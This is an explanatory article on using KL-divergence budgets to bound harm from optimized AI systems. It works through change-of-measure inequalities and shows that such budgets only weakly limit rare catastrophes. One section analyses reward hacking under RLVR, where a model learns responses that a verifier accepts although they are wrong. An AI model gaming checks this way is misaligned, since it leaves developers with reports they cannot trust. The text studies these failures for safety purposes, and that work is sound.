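# Bounding harm with a KL divergence budget: what change-of-measure inequalities guarantee

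## What is a KL budget, and why would it limit harm?

A KL budget is an upper limit on how far one probability distribution may move from another, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced this measure in 1951 as a tool for telling two statistical hypotheses apart. In AI safety, the distributions are usually over a system's outputs, such as a language model's answers to a prompt or an agent's actions. One distribution comes from a system with a good safety record, and the other comes from an optimized version of that system or a stronger replacement. The budget is intended to allow better outputs while preserving the safety record.

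The base distribution, P, is the trusted one, and the selected distribution, Q, is the optimized one. The optimizer that turns P into Q may be a training algorithm, a filter, or a rule that draws fifty outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Each relies on a score that never exactly matches what its designers want. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) attribute errors in learned scores to insufficient data and human biases, among other things. They cite an agent that learned to play a racing video game and got a high score without completing the course. Optimizing hard for a flawed score may concentrate Q on outputs that score well but do harm.

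The hope is that if Q stays close to P, P's safety record carries over to Q. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, write that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy stay very unlikely under this kind of constraint. (A policy is a system's rule for choosing outputs.) They assume only that the base policy can be trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. It may be dull or wrong about many other things.

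### From ratios to a budget

Take a single output y. The density ratio Q(y)/P(y) is the factor by which selection has raised or lowered its probability, and the logarithm of that factor is the log ratio. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over outputs drawn from Q:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / P(y) ), summed over all outputs y.

A KL budget of k requires that KL(Q‖P) ≤ k. The divergence is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. Papers use different units, so a budget of 10 (bits) in one paper may be the same as a budget of 6.9 (nats) in another.

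Suppose a system has only three possible outputs, and an optimizer that rewards pleasing answers has shifted the probabilities like this:

| Output | P | Q | Density ratio | Log ratio (nats) | Q × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct answer | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.243 |
| Flattering answer with a small error | 0.29 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.402 |
| Dangerous instructions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 7 | 1.946 | 0.136 |

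The last column adds up to about 0.30 nats, or 0.43 bits. Outputs that are less likely under Q than under P contribute negative terms, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same distribution.

In the bottom row, dangerous instructions have become seven times as likely, yet they account for less than half of a small total. This is because the formula weights each log ratio by Q(y), and Q still produces them only 7% of the time. Most of the difficulty with KL budgets arises because an average can stay low while one rare output has a high ratio.

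Cohen and colleagues interpret KL divergence in terms of an observer who sees an output and tries to tell whether P or Q produced it. If Q did, KL(Q‖P) is the amount of evidence for Q that the observer should expect to gain. An output carrying exactly 1 nat of evidence for Q raises the probability of Q from 50% to about 73%. So a system within 1 nat of its base is fairly hard to tell from its base on a typical output.

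### Why the order of the arguments matters

Swapping the arguments of a KL divergence changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the table above, KL(P‖Q) is 0.26 nats, while KL(Q‖P) is 0.30. That gap is small, but it becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that the other considers possible.

Suppose now that P gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0, so the base never produces dangerous instructions, and that Q produces them 1% of the time but otherwise behaves exactly as P does. The sum for KL(Q‖P) then contains the term 0.01 · ln(0.01/0). Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, adopt the convention that a positive number divided by zero is infinite. KL(Q‖P) is therefore infinite, and no finite budget admits this Q. The other order gives KL(P‖Q) = ln(1/0.99), about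 0.01 nats, so even a small budget would allow the new dangerous behaviour if it were mistakenly written in that order.

If Q instead comes from a filter that deletes the dangerous instructions from P and leaves the other two outputs in the table in their old proportions, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.01 nats and KL(P‖Q) is infinite. KL(Q‖P) therefore penalizes doing things the base would not do, and only slightly penalizes giving up things the base did rarely. This order suits safety, which is why Cohen and colleagues call it the "safety-conscious" choice. Machine-learning papers often call KL(Q‖P) the reverse KL divergence.

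If a set of outputs has probability zero under P, it also has probability zero under every Q with finite KL(Q‖P), whatever the size of the budget. Mathematicians say that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. This is the strongest guarantee in the subject, but it is nearly useless for language models. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) notes that models with a standard softmax layer (the step that converts scores into probabilities) typically share the same support, meaning that an output possible for one is possible for the other. The probabilities of whole sequences can still be astronomically small, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes.

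Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, computed the probability of 758 passages of protected text under a model trained without those works. Each passage was 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The median surprisal (the logarithm of one over the probability) was 204.8 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹. Nobody will ever see such an event by chance, but its log ratio is finite, so a large enough budget allows it. For language models, the useful question is therefore how far a budget lets Q raise a small but nonzero probability.

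### Two ways to count harm

Some harms are best treated as yes-or-no events. Let the harm event H be the set of outputs that count as harmful, with p = P(H) and q = Q(H). In the table, if H contains only the dangerous instructions, p = 0.01 and q = 0.07. We want to know how large q can become.

Other harms vary in severity, so we assign each output y a number h(y) for the damage it does. The expected harm is the average of h(y) over the outputs a system produces. If the three outputs in the table score 0, 1 and 100, the expected harm is 0.29 + 1 = 1.29 under P and 0.58 + 7 = 7.58 under Q. For harms of this kind, the question is how large the average can become.

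The two questions have the same answer when h takes only the values 0 and 1, because the average of a yes-or-no label is the probability of a yes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) defines its "unsafe rate" this way, as the average of a label that an automated judge assigns to each response. When h can take other values, the answers can differ greatly. A system that does one unit of damage every time has the same expected harm as one that does a million units of damage one time in a million, but the first is far more likely to do damage on any given use. A bound on q also doesn't limit how large the harm is when H occurs.

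### Where such budgets occur

The most common setting is the training of language models by reinforcement learning. The training algorithm pushes the model towards outputs with a high reward and subtracts a penalty proportional to KL(Q‖P), where P is the model before this stage of training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as ubiquitous. The penalty does not by itself cap the divergence, but Kwa and colleagues point out that developers often adjust its coefficient during training to hold the divergence near a target, which comes close to a budget.

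A budget can also apply while a finished model generates text. A method by He and colleagues combines a strong "risky" model, whose training data may include copyrighted books, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The user picks a total budget, and the method follows the risky model as closely as the budget allows. The harm event here is copying protected text.

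A third use, still mostly a proposal, combines a powerful model of unknown safety with a weaker model that has a good record. The developer blends their output probabilities so that the result stays within a fixed divergence of the weaker model. The mathematics is the same as in the copyright case. He et al. suggest that their method would suit any capable generator that has to stay within bounds set by a trusted reference.

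### What a guarantee needs

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, prove a result that contains every part of a guarantee in one line. Suppose that no output is more than 2^k times as likely under Q as under P. Adding up over the outputs in H gives

Q(H) ≤ 2^k · P(H).

The right-hand side of the inequality contains the base's harm rate, P(H), and a budget, k, which Vyas and colleagues measure in bits. The inequality relates these to Q(H), the quantity people care about. The guarantee requires the base's harm rate, the budget and the inequality, and any of them can be missing in practice.

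The base harm rate depends on the prompt. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says "print the following text", followed by an entire copyrighted work. Even a model that has never seen the work will copy it out with high probability, so P(H) is not small on that prompt, and staying close to P gives no protection. They regard this as the right result for copyright, since nobody blames a word processor when a user pastes text into it, but that analogy is less reassuring for a bomb recipe. Vijayavallabh makes the same point about the choice of base: a selection rule applied to a model trained on the open web can satisfy a tight budget without guaranteeing anything about copyright, because the base may already have memorized the books.

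It is hard to check whether a model stays within its KL budget. Shah and colleagues explain that nobody can compute the exact divergence between two language models over whole sequences, because there are far too many sequences, so training algorithms estimate it from samples. They also show that some popular ways of using the estimate in training produce gradients that differ from the true gradient of the KL penalty. Vyas and colleagues define a k-bit guarantee as one that holds for every prompt, but the usual training objective averages the divergence over a set of training prompts, and that average can be low even when the divergence is large on a few of them.

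Latif and colleagues report a case where the KL budget did not cover the conditions in which most people would use the model. They trained a small reasoning model to be safer, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a KL penalty. During training, the model also saw a guardrail, an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The logged divergence was tiny, with a mean that stayed below about 0.0019. But users of an open model will mostly run it without the guardrail, and the training penalty never measured the divergence in that setting. Latif and colleagues conclude that the small logged values do not bound the change in the unsafe rate in plain chat. Their tests showed that this rate hardly moved, from 15.4% to 15.3%, which the KL log could not have established.

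The remaining part is an inequality that bounds a probability or an average under Q using quantities computed under P and a divergence between the two. Mathematicians call these change-of-measure inequalities. The one that Vyas and colleagues prove is easy to use, but it requires a cap on the density ratio of every output. A KL budget caps only the average log ratio, so it needs different inequalities.

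### A running example

Suppose one in a million outputs from the base distribution is harmful, so p = 0.000001, and the budget is k = 1 nat per output. If the harm rate is correct and the budget holds, how large can q be?

The budget of one nat is at least small enough to rule out H happening every time. Vijayavallabh proves that a budget equal to or greater than an event's surprisal allows that event to happen every time, and the surprisal of H is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats.

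With a KL budget of 1 nat and no further conditions, the probability of harm q can rise by more than a factor of e, from one in a million to above 2.7 in a million. If the budget instead limited the density ratio of every output to e, q could not exceed 2.7 in a million, by the argument that Vyas and colleagues use. To get a similar bound from KL divergence, they have to assume that the log ratio rarely strays far from its average, and the bound still includes a small extra term for the cases where it does. A KL budget does not guarantee that this assumption holds.

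## How likely can a harmful event become under a given budget?

In the running example, with a base harm rate of one in a million and a budget of 1 nat, the harm rate can rise to at most about 9.5%, and some selected distribution within the budget reaches that maximum. Calculating it means solving one inequality numerically. Simpler formulas give looser bounds, from 12% to 80% in this example, so a safety argument that uses a loose one can look much weaker than it is.

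### Sorting the outputs into two groups

Suppose we forget everything about an output except whether it is harmful. Let Q_H be the distribution of Q's outputs when we keep only the harmful ones, and Q_S the distribution when we keep only the safe ones. Define P_H and P_S in the same way for the base. A harmful output y then has probability q · Q_H(y) under Q and p · P_H(y) under P, so its log ratio splits into two parts:

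ln( Q(y)/P(y) ) = ln( q/p ) + ln( Q_H(y)/P_H(y) ).

The log ratio of a safe output splits in the same way, with 1 − q and 1 − p in place of q and p. Averaging over everything Q produces gives

KL(Q‖P) = kl(q‖p) + q · KL(Q_H‖P_H) + (1 − q) · KL(Q_S‖P_S).

The first term on the right is the binary KL divergence, which is the divergence between two yes-or-no variables with probabilities q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q · ln( q/p ) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

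The other two terms measure how much selection has reshuffled the outputs within each group. Neither can be negative, so

kl(q‖p) ≤ KL(Q‖P) ≤ k.

This is the simplest case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing the outputs of two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Here the processing replaces each output with "yes" or "no".

The three-output system from the previous section had a total divergence of 0.30 nats, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.07. The binary divergence between those two rates is only 0.08 nats. The other 0.22 nats came from the shift from plain answers to flattering ones, which has nothing to do with H. If the optimizer had used all 0.30 nats to make dangerous instructions more likely, it could have raised their probability to 15.7%.

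The data-processing inequality also covers random processing, so H can be a chance consequence of an output as well as a set of outputs. For example, H could be an injury to a user who acts on bad medical advice. The same bound then applies to the injury rate, provided that a given output is equally likely to lead to injury whichever system produced it. That condition can fail, because users may act more readily on advice from a system with a better reputation, and a divergence between output distributions can't account for that. If an unreliable classifier is used to identify harmful outputs, the inequality bounds the rate of flagged outputs, which may differ from the rate of harmful ones.

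### The exact answer

For a fixed p, kl(q‖p) is zero when q = p and rises as q increases, to ln(1/p) at q = 1. If the budget is at least ln(1/p), then q can be 1, in line with Vijayavallabh's result about surprisal. If the budget k is smaller, exactly one value of q above p satisfies kl(q‖p) = k, and no distribution within the budget has a harm rate above that value.

Reweighting P between the two groups gives a distribution that reaches this value, which we call q*. The reweighting multiplies the probability of every harmful output by q*/p and that of every safe output by (1 − q*)/(1 − p). The new probabilities add up to 1, and the harm rate is q*. The proportions within each group don't change, so the two reshuffling terms are zero and the total divergence is exactly k. Improving the bound therefore requires assumptions beyond p and k.

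No formula gives q* directly. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, points out, the binary divergence has no analytic inverse, but a computer can invert it numerically. For a rare harm it is also easy to do by hand. First rewrite the binary divergence as

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(1/p) + (1 − q) · ln( 1/(1 − p) ) − h(q),

where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is positive (about a millionth of a nat here), so dropping it can only loosen the bound. What remains is

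q ≤ ( k + h(q) ) / ln(1/p).

With p at one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.816. The unknown q appears on both sides, but we can start from the fact that a coin's entropy is never more than ln 2, or 0.693 nats:

1. With h(q) ≤ 0.693, q is at most 1.693/13.816, or 12.3%.
2. A coin that lands heads at most 12.3% of the time has an entropy of at most 0.372, so q is at most 1.372/13.816, or 9.9%.
3. At 9.9% the entropy is at most 0.324, which brings q down to 9.6%.
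4. Further rounds settle at 9.51%.

As a check, the density ratio on H is now about 95,000, and its logarithm is 11.46. Q produces harmful outputs 9.51% of the time, so they contribute 0.0951 × 11.46 = 1.09 nats. Every safe output is slightly less likely than before, with a log ratio of −0.10, so the safe outputs contribute −0.09 nats, which brings the total to 1 nat.

In the previous section, a cap of e on every density ratio held q to 2.7 in a million. Limiting the average log ratio to 1 nat allows a harm rate about 35,000 times higher, because the average weights each output's log ratio by how often Q produces that output. Harmful outputs have a log ratio of roughly 11.5 nats, so a budget of 1 nat allows harm on about one output in eleven. Reducing p lowers this limit only a little, since ln(1/p) grows slowly as p shrinks.

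This worst case requires an optimizer whose score gives all harmful outputs the same value and all other outputs a single lower value. An optimizer that also changes the system's tone, length or helpfulness uses some of its budget on those changes, as in the flattery example. But a developer who claims that harmless changes used most of the budget needs evidence about the score, because the size of the budget doesn't show how the optimizer used it.

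### Simpler bounds and what they lose

Stopping after the first step of the calculation above gives a formula that needs no iteration:

q ≤ ( k + ln 2 ) / ln(1/p).

It gives 12.3% in the running example, against the exact 9.5%. The error comes entirely from replacing the entropy h(q) with its maximum value. This error is almost zero when q is close to one half, but large when the budget is tiny. With a budget of zero, Q and P are identical and the true harm rate is one in a million, yet the formula's bound is still 5%.

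A much better-known bound is Pinsker's inequality. It concerns total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by √(k/2), so for any harm event

q ≤ p + √(k/2).

In the running example the right-hand side is about 71%. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof that also shows why the result is so far off. (He credits the idea to lecture notes by Yihong Wu.) The proof first reduces the problem to two outcomes, as above, and then writes the binary divergence as an integral:

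kl(q‖p) = ∫ (q − x) / ( x(1 − x) ) dx, for x running from p to q.

The product x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, so replacing it with 1/4 can only make the integral smaller. The new integral is 2(q − p)², and setting 2(q − p)² ≤ k gives Pinsker's bound. The replacement is nearly exact for x near one half, but for x near one in a million, 1/4 is about 250,000 times larger than x(1 − x). Most of the KL divergence needed to make a rare event likely comes from small values of x, and Pinsker's inequality leaves out most of that contribution.

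We can easily recover part of the loss by noting that x(1 − x) is at most q for every x between p and q, which gives kl(q‖p) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q). *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) calls this a localized Pinsker inequality, and notes that any version meant to hold for all pairs of probabilities must be looser by a huge factor. With a budget of 0.01 nats and a baseline harm rate of one in a million, the localized version limits the probability of harm to about 2%, compared with 7% from Pinsker's inequality and an exact maximum of 0.16%. With a budget of 1 nat, however, the localized version doesn't rule out any probability of harm.

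Pinsker's bound is also vacuous for budgets of 2 nats or more, because √(k/2) is then at least 1 and total variation distance can't exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality bounds the distance by √(1 − e^(−k)), which stays below 1 for every finite budget. Canonne also includes a proof of this inequality. It starts from the overlap between the distributions, Σ min(P, Q), which equals one minus the total variation distance. The corresponding sum of maxima, Σ max(P, Q), equals one plus the distance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two sums is at least the square of Σ √(P·Q), which is at least e^(−k) by Jensen's inequality. Since the product equals one minus the squared distance, rearranging gives the bound.

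At 1 nat the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 79.5%, which is worse than Pinsker's. Canonne shows that it is never worse by more than a factor of √2, and according to *On f-Divergences* (2018) it is better than Pinsker's above about 1.594 nats. However, the bound does not depend on how rare the harm is. At 3 nats it is 97.5%, while the true maximum for a one-in-a-million harm is 26%.

One more approximation covers budgets much smaller than p. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) expands the binary divergence for two nearby probabilities, and finds that its leading term is the squared gap divided by twice the variance of the yes-or-no variable. That variance is p(1 − p), so

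q ≈ p + √( 2p(1 − p)k ).

For p at one in a million and a budget k of one hundred-millionth of a nat, the approximation gives a maximum probability of 1.14 in a million. The exact maximum is 1.145 in a million, and Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 72 in a million. The approximation starts to fail when the budget is as large as p. At k = p, it gives a maximum increase of 2.4 times for a rare harm, but the true factor is e, or about 2.7. Capping every density ratio at e guarantees the same limit, so a KL budget has to be about a millionth of a nat to protect against a one-in-a-million harm as well as that cap does.

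The table compares the exact maximum with the three bounds that hold for any budget.

| Base harm rate p | Budget k (nats) | Exact maximum q | (k + ln 2)/ln(1/p) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 | 36.6% | 58.4% | 37.1% | 40.0% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 14.5% | 30.5% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 1 | 68.9% | 73.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 2.7% | 15.3% | 8.1% | 11.0% |
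| 1% | 1 | 35.7% | 36.8% | 71.7% | 80.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 9.5% | 12.3% | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 25.9% | 26.7% | vacuous | 97.5% |

Pinsker's inequality is good enough when the harm is common and the budget is small. For small budgets, it overstates the possible increase in the harm rate by a factor of 1/(2√(p(1 − p))). The factor is 1.09 when p is 30% and 1.7 when p is 10%, which hardly matters for a harm like an unhelpful answer. It is 5 when p is 1%, and 500 when p is one in a million.

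Pinsker's bound is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows p. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, looks for the best possible bound on total variation that depends on the KL divergence alone. For a budget of 1 nat, the largest gap between q and p is about 66 percentage points, which occurs when p is about 25%. Pinsker's bound is close to that, at 71 points. It is so poor for catastrophes because it has to hold for an event with a base rate of 25% as well as for one with a base rate of one in a million, so a developer who uses it gets no benefit from knowing that the base rate is tiny.

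For rare events, the explicit formula is a better shortcut than Pinsker's bound unless the budget is very small. The exact calculation takes only a few lines of code, so there is little reason to use Pinsker's bound for a catastrophe in a safety case.

### The same budget in the wrong order

All of this assumes that the budget limits KL(Q‖P). If it limits KL(P‖Q) instead, the data-processing inequality gives kl(p‖q) ≤ k, with the two probabilities swapped:

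p · ln( p/q ) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ k.

When p is tiny, the first term is close to zero and the second is close to ln(1/(1 − q)). The condition becomes q ≤ 1 − e^(−k), which does not depend on p. A budget of 1 nat therefore allows a harm rate of about 63%, whether the base's harm rate is one in a million outputs, one in a trillion or zero.

This is because KL(P‖Q) averages over the base's outputs, which are almost never harmful. The divergence therefore depends almost entirely on how much Q lowers the probability of safe outputs to make room for H. At 63% harm, each safe output keeps about 37% of its old probability, which gives a divergence of 1 nat.

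This also partly explains why Pinsker's inequality is weak. Total variation distance is the same in both directions, so the inequality holds for a budget on either KL(Q‖P) or KL(P‖Q). Any bound that ignores the order must allow at least 63% at 1 nat, because a budget in the wrong order allows that much. The 9.5% in the running example requires both the right order and an inequality that makes use of it.

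### A bound on reward hacking

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies Pinsker's inequality to a harm that developers already see in training. The setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automated checker (the verifier) accepts or rejects each response, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests. The paper calls a response a hack if the verifier accepts it even though it is wrong. The harm event H is the set of all prompt-response pairs in which the response is a hack.

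Their analysis first derives a budget from a penalty. The training objective is the acceptance rate minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, where β is the regularization coefficient, the price per nat. They idealize training as a smooth climb along the exact gradient, so that the objective never falls. Suppose training starts at the reference model, where the divergence is zero and the acceptance rate is a. The objective then starts at a. At any later time the acceptance rate is at most 1, and the objective is still at least a, so β times the divergence can be at most 1 − a. This gives

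KL(Q‖P) ≤ (1 − a)/β.

Pinsker's inequality then says that the probability of a hack differs from its value under the reference model by at most √(KL/2).

As an invented example, suppose the verifier accepts 40% of the reference model's responses, one response in a thousand is a hack, and β is 1, so that the penalty for one nat of divergence equals the difference in reward between acceptance and rejection. The divergence is then at most 0.6 nats. Pinsker's inequality allows the hack rate to rise to about 55%, while the exact calculation allows 14.7%. If β is 0.1, the divergence can reach 6 nats. Pinsker's bound then exceeds 100% and rules nothing out, while the exact maximum is 91%. Replacing Pinsker's inequality with the exact inversion would strengthen the result without further assumptions, but under a weak penalty it would still allow hacks on most responses.

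Moya and colleagues note that their bound limits how far the hack rate can move, but not in which direction. The rate is therefore guaranteed to be low only if it was low in the reference model and the divergence is small. They also prove that no method relying only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct responses. Two worlds can have the same verifier even though the accepted responses that are correct in one are wrong in the other. Training runs identically in both, because the KL penalty depends on the model and the reference, and the reward depends on the verifier. Any update that reduces hacks in the first world therefore reduces correct responses in the second.

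Like the usual training penalty, the divergence here is averaged over prompts, so the bound limits only the average hack rate. The divergence limit of (1 − a)/β holds only if the objective never falls. Real training takes noisy steps of finite size, which can lower the objective, so a developer would have to measure the divergence before relying on the second half of the argument.

### A bound for planning against a hostile environment

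The same inequalities appear in robust reinforcement learning, where the environment's distribution changes and the agent must plan for the worst case. The agent has a nominal model P that gives the probability of each next state, and an imagined adversary may replace P with any Q for which KL(Q‖P) is within the budget. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studies how many samples from the nominal model the agent needs to find a nearly optimal plan.

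Part of the answer depends on how much likelier the adversary can make a single next state, which is the problem of this section with that state as H. The proof keeps the term for that state and replaces every other term in the divergence with a simple lower bound, based on the fact that u · ln(u/v) is at least u − v. In the notation used here, the result is

q · ln( q/p ) − q + p ≤ k.

This is a very good approximation for rare events. In the running example it gives 9.55%, against the exact 9.51%. But it has q in two places, and Wang and colleagues want an explicit limit on the density ratio. They get one by dividing through by q and then replacing k/q with the larger k/p, which leads to

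q ≤ p · exp( 1 + k/p ).

That last replacement is harmless when k is no larger than p, but otherwise it makes the bound far too loose. In the running example the exponent is 1,000,001. The paper therefore takes the smallest of three bounds: this one, the limit from Pinsker's inequality, and 1, since no probability can exceed 1. With a budget of 1 nat and a next state that has a probability of one in a million, Pinsker's limit is the smallest, and it allows the state to become about 707,000 times as likely. The true maximum is about 95,000 times. With a budget of a millionth of a nat, the exponential bound is the smallest. It allows a factor of 7.4, compared with 708 from Pinsker's inequality and a true maximum of about 2.7.

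Wang and colleagues also cover budgets large enough for the adversary to make any possible next state certain. With such a budget, the nominal probabilities no longer affect the best plan, and the agent has to prepare for the worst sequence of states that could occur.

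## Why is the guarantee so weak for rare catastrophes?

A developer who makes the base system a million times safer might hope that the optimized system becomes a million times safer as well. A fixed KL budget guarantees much less than that. The highest harm rate it allows is roughly k/ln(1/p), and ln(1/p) grows very slowly as p shrinks. With a budget of 1 nat the figures are:

| Base harm rate p | k/ln(1/p) | Exact maximum q | Possible increase, q/p |
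|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 14.5% | 22.1% | 221 times |
| 1 in a million | 7.2% | 9.5% | 95,000 times |
| 1 in a billion | 4.8% | 5.9% | 59 million times |
| 1 in a trillion | 3.6% | 4.3% | 43 billion times |

Lowering the base rate p from one in a million to one in a trillion only cuts the maximum from 9.5% to 4.3%. Each halving of the maximum requires roughly squaring p, so the next one takes a base rate of one in a trillion trillion. Vijayavallabh measured protected passages that had a typical probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹ under a model that had never seen them. A budget of 1 nat still allows a system to reproduce such a passage about once in 200 outputs.

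### Proving the rate in both directions

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves this rate while comparing ways to keep a trained system close to its earlier behaviour. His lemma concerns a system with one rare action and several equally likely common ones. He calls KL(Q‖P) the forward divergence, where many machine-learning papers call it the reverse, but the formula is the same. Under a fixed budget, the largest probability that Q can give the rare action is of order 1/ln(1/p). (Under a fixed limit on the chi-squared divergence, it would be of order √p, which is far smaller.)

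For the upper bound, Russo merges all the common actions into one group, which leaves the binary divergence:

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(1/p) + q · ln q + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ k.

As p shrinks toward zero with k fixed, the first term would grow without limit if q stayed above some positive value. The other two terms can't offset this growth, because their sum is never below −ln 2. So q must approach zero, and the last two terms then approach zero as well. This leaves q · ln(1/p) ≤ k plus a vanishing error, so q is at most about k/ln(1/p).

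For the lower bound, Russo tries q = c/ln(1/p), where c is a constant smaller than k. The first term is exactly c, and the others again vanish as p shrinks. The total drops below k once p is small enough, so this q is within the budget. Since c can be as close to k as we like, the lower bound matches the upper bound.

A different construction gives the lower bound without taking a limit. The system flips a coin that lands heads with probability k/ln(1/p). On tails, it samples from the base as usual. On heads, it draws one of the base's harmful outputs, in their usual proportions. A system that always drew from the harmful outputs would have a divergence of ln(1/p), since each of its outputs would be 1/p times as likely as under the base. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture of two systems has at most the weighted average of their divergences. The base's divergence from itself is zero, so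 the mixture's is at most k, and its harm rate is at least k/ln(1/p).

Combined with the simple formula from the previous section, this puts the exact maximum q* between two expressions for any budget up to ln(1/p):

k/ln(1/p) ≤ q* ≤ (k + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

### Why a huge density ratio costs so little

Raising the probability of harm from p to q adds only about q · ln(q/p) to the KL divergence, so a system can behave exactly like the base 93% of the time, do harm the other 7%, and still stay within 1 nat of the base.

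Suppose the developer makes the base ten times safer, lowering p from one in a million to one in ten million. The log ratio of a harmful output rises by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At a harm rate of 9.5%, that adds only 0.22 nats to the divergence. The optimizer can meet its budget again by lowering the harm rate to 7.9%. Under a cap on every density ratio, the same improvement in the base would cut the permitted harm rate tenfold.

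Statisticians who plan for extreme events have met the same problem. An engineer with 200 years of wind records may need to know what speed a skyscraper will face about once in 1,000 years. The engineer has to extrapolate from a fitted model, which may be wrong, and a cautious one looks for the worst case among all distributions close to it. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) shows that if "close" means within a fixed KL divergence, then however small the limit, some distribution within it exceeds high levels with a probability that falls only like 1/ln²(1/p), where p is the fitted model's probability of exceeding the same level. (The logarithm is squared because a single distribution has to keep its probabilities this large at every high level at once, while the bound on q concerns one event.) Such distributions often have an infinite mean or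 variance, and Blanchet and Murthy call the resulting analyses "neither useful nor interesting."

Limiting the divergence in both directions doesn't solve the problem. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) considers a limit on the sum of KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q), and finds that for losses that follow a power law, the worst case again shrinks like k/ln(1/p). In the running example, limiting the sum to 1 nat lowers the maximum only from 9.5% to 8.7%.

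### How small the budget would have to be

We can also start from a harm rate that would be acceptable and ask which budget guarantees it. The answer is kl(q‖p), with the acceptable rate as q. For a harm that stays rare, the largest budget that limits the increase to a factor of M is approximately

k ≈ p · ( M · ln M − M + 1 ).

For a base harm rate of one in a million, the exact budgets are:

| Highest acceptable harm rate | Largest budget that guarantees it (nats) |
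|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 0.00000039 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000014 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00036 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0059 |
| 1% | 0.082 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 6.2 |

Guaranteeing at most a tenfold rise in the probability of harm takes a budget of about 0.000014 nats. With that budget, an observer would need about 71,000 outputs, on average, to gather one nat of evidence for telling the two systems apart. A system so close to its base also can't be much better than it. If rewards follow a normal distribution under the base, a budget of k nats can raise the average reward by at most √(2k) standard deviations. That is 1.4 standard deviations for 1 nat, but only 0.005 for the budget that limits harm to a tenfold rise.

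A larger budget of 10 nats allows the rate of a one-in-a-million harm to rise to about 76%. The bound becomes vacuous at 13.8 nats, so a budget of 20 nats guarantees nothing about such a harm. Cohen and colleagues gave their language-model agents budgets of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation.

### In what sense unlikely outcomes stay unlikely

Cohen and colleagues state that KL regularization keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base. This is true of impossible outcomes, which remain impossible under any finite budget, and it is true in the limit, because q goes to zero as p does. But the limit doesn't help at realistic probabilities. For a budget of 1 nat to guarantee a harm rate of at most one in a million, p would have to be a decimal with more than 434,000 zeros after the point.

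The statement is easier to defend as a comparison with other limits. Cohen and colleagues consider a limit on total variation distance, under which Q may raise the probability of any event by up to a fixed amount. If that amount is 9.5 percentage points, harm can reach 9.5% even when the base never causes it, whereas a KL budget permits less harm as the base gets safer. They also prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the proxy reward, and they expect those actions to be dangerous.

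A fixed penalty on KL divergence can limit rare harms better than a fixed budget. *SAGE* (2026) gives a theorem for rewards between 0 and R and a constant penalty of β per nat. If the base earns a nonzero reward with probability p, the optimum differs from the base by at most (exp(R/β) − 1) · p in total variation. So if only harmful outputs earn a reward, their probability can rise by at most a factor of exp(R/β), however rare they are. This is because the optimum stays closer to the base as rewarded outputs get rarer, whereas a fixed budget would still allow the same divergence. The factor is still more than 22,000 when R is ten times β.

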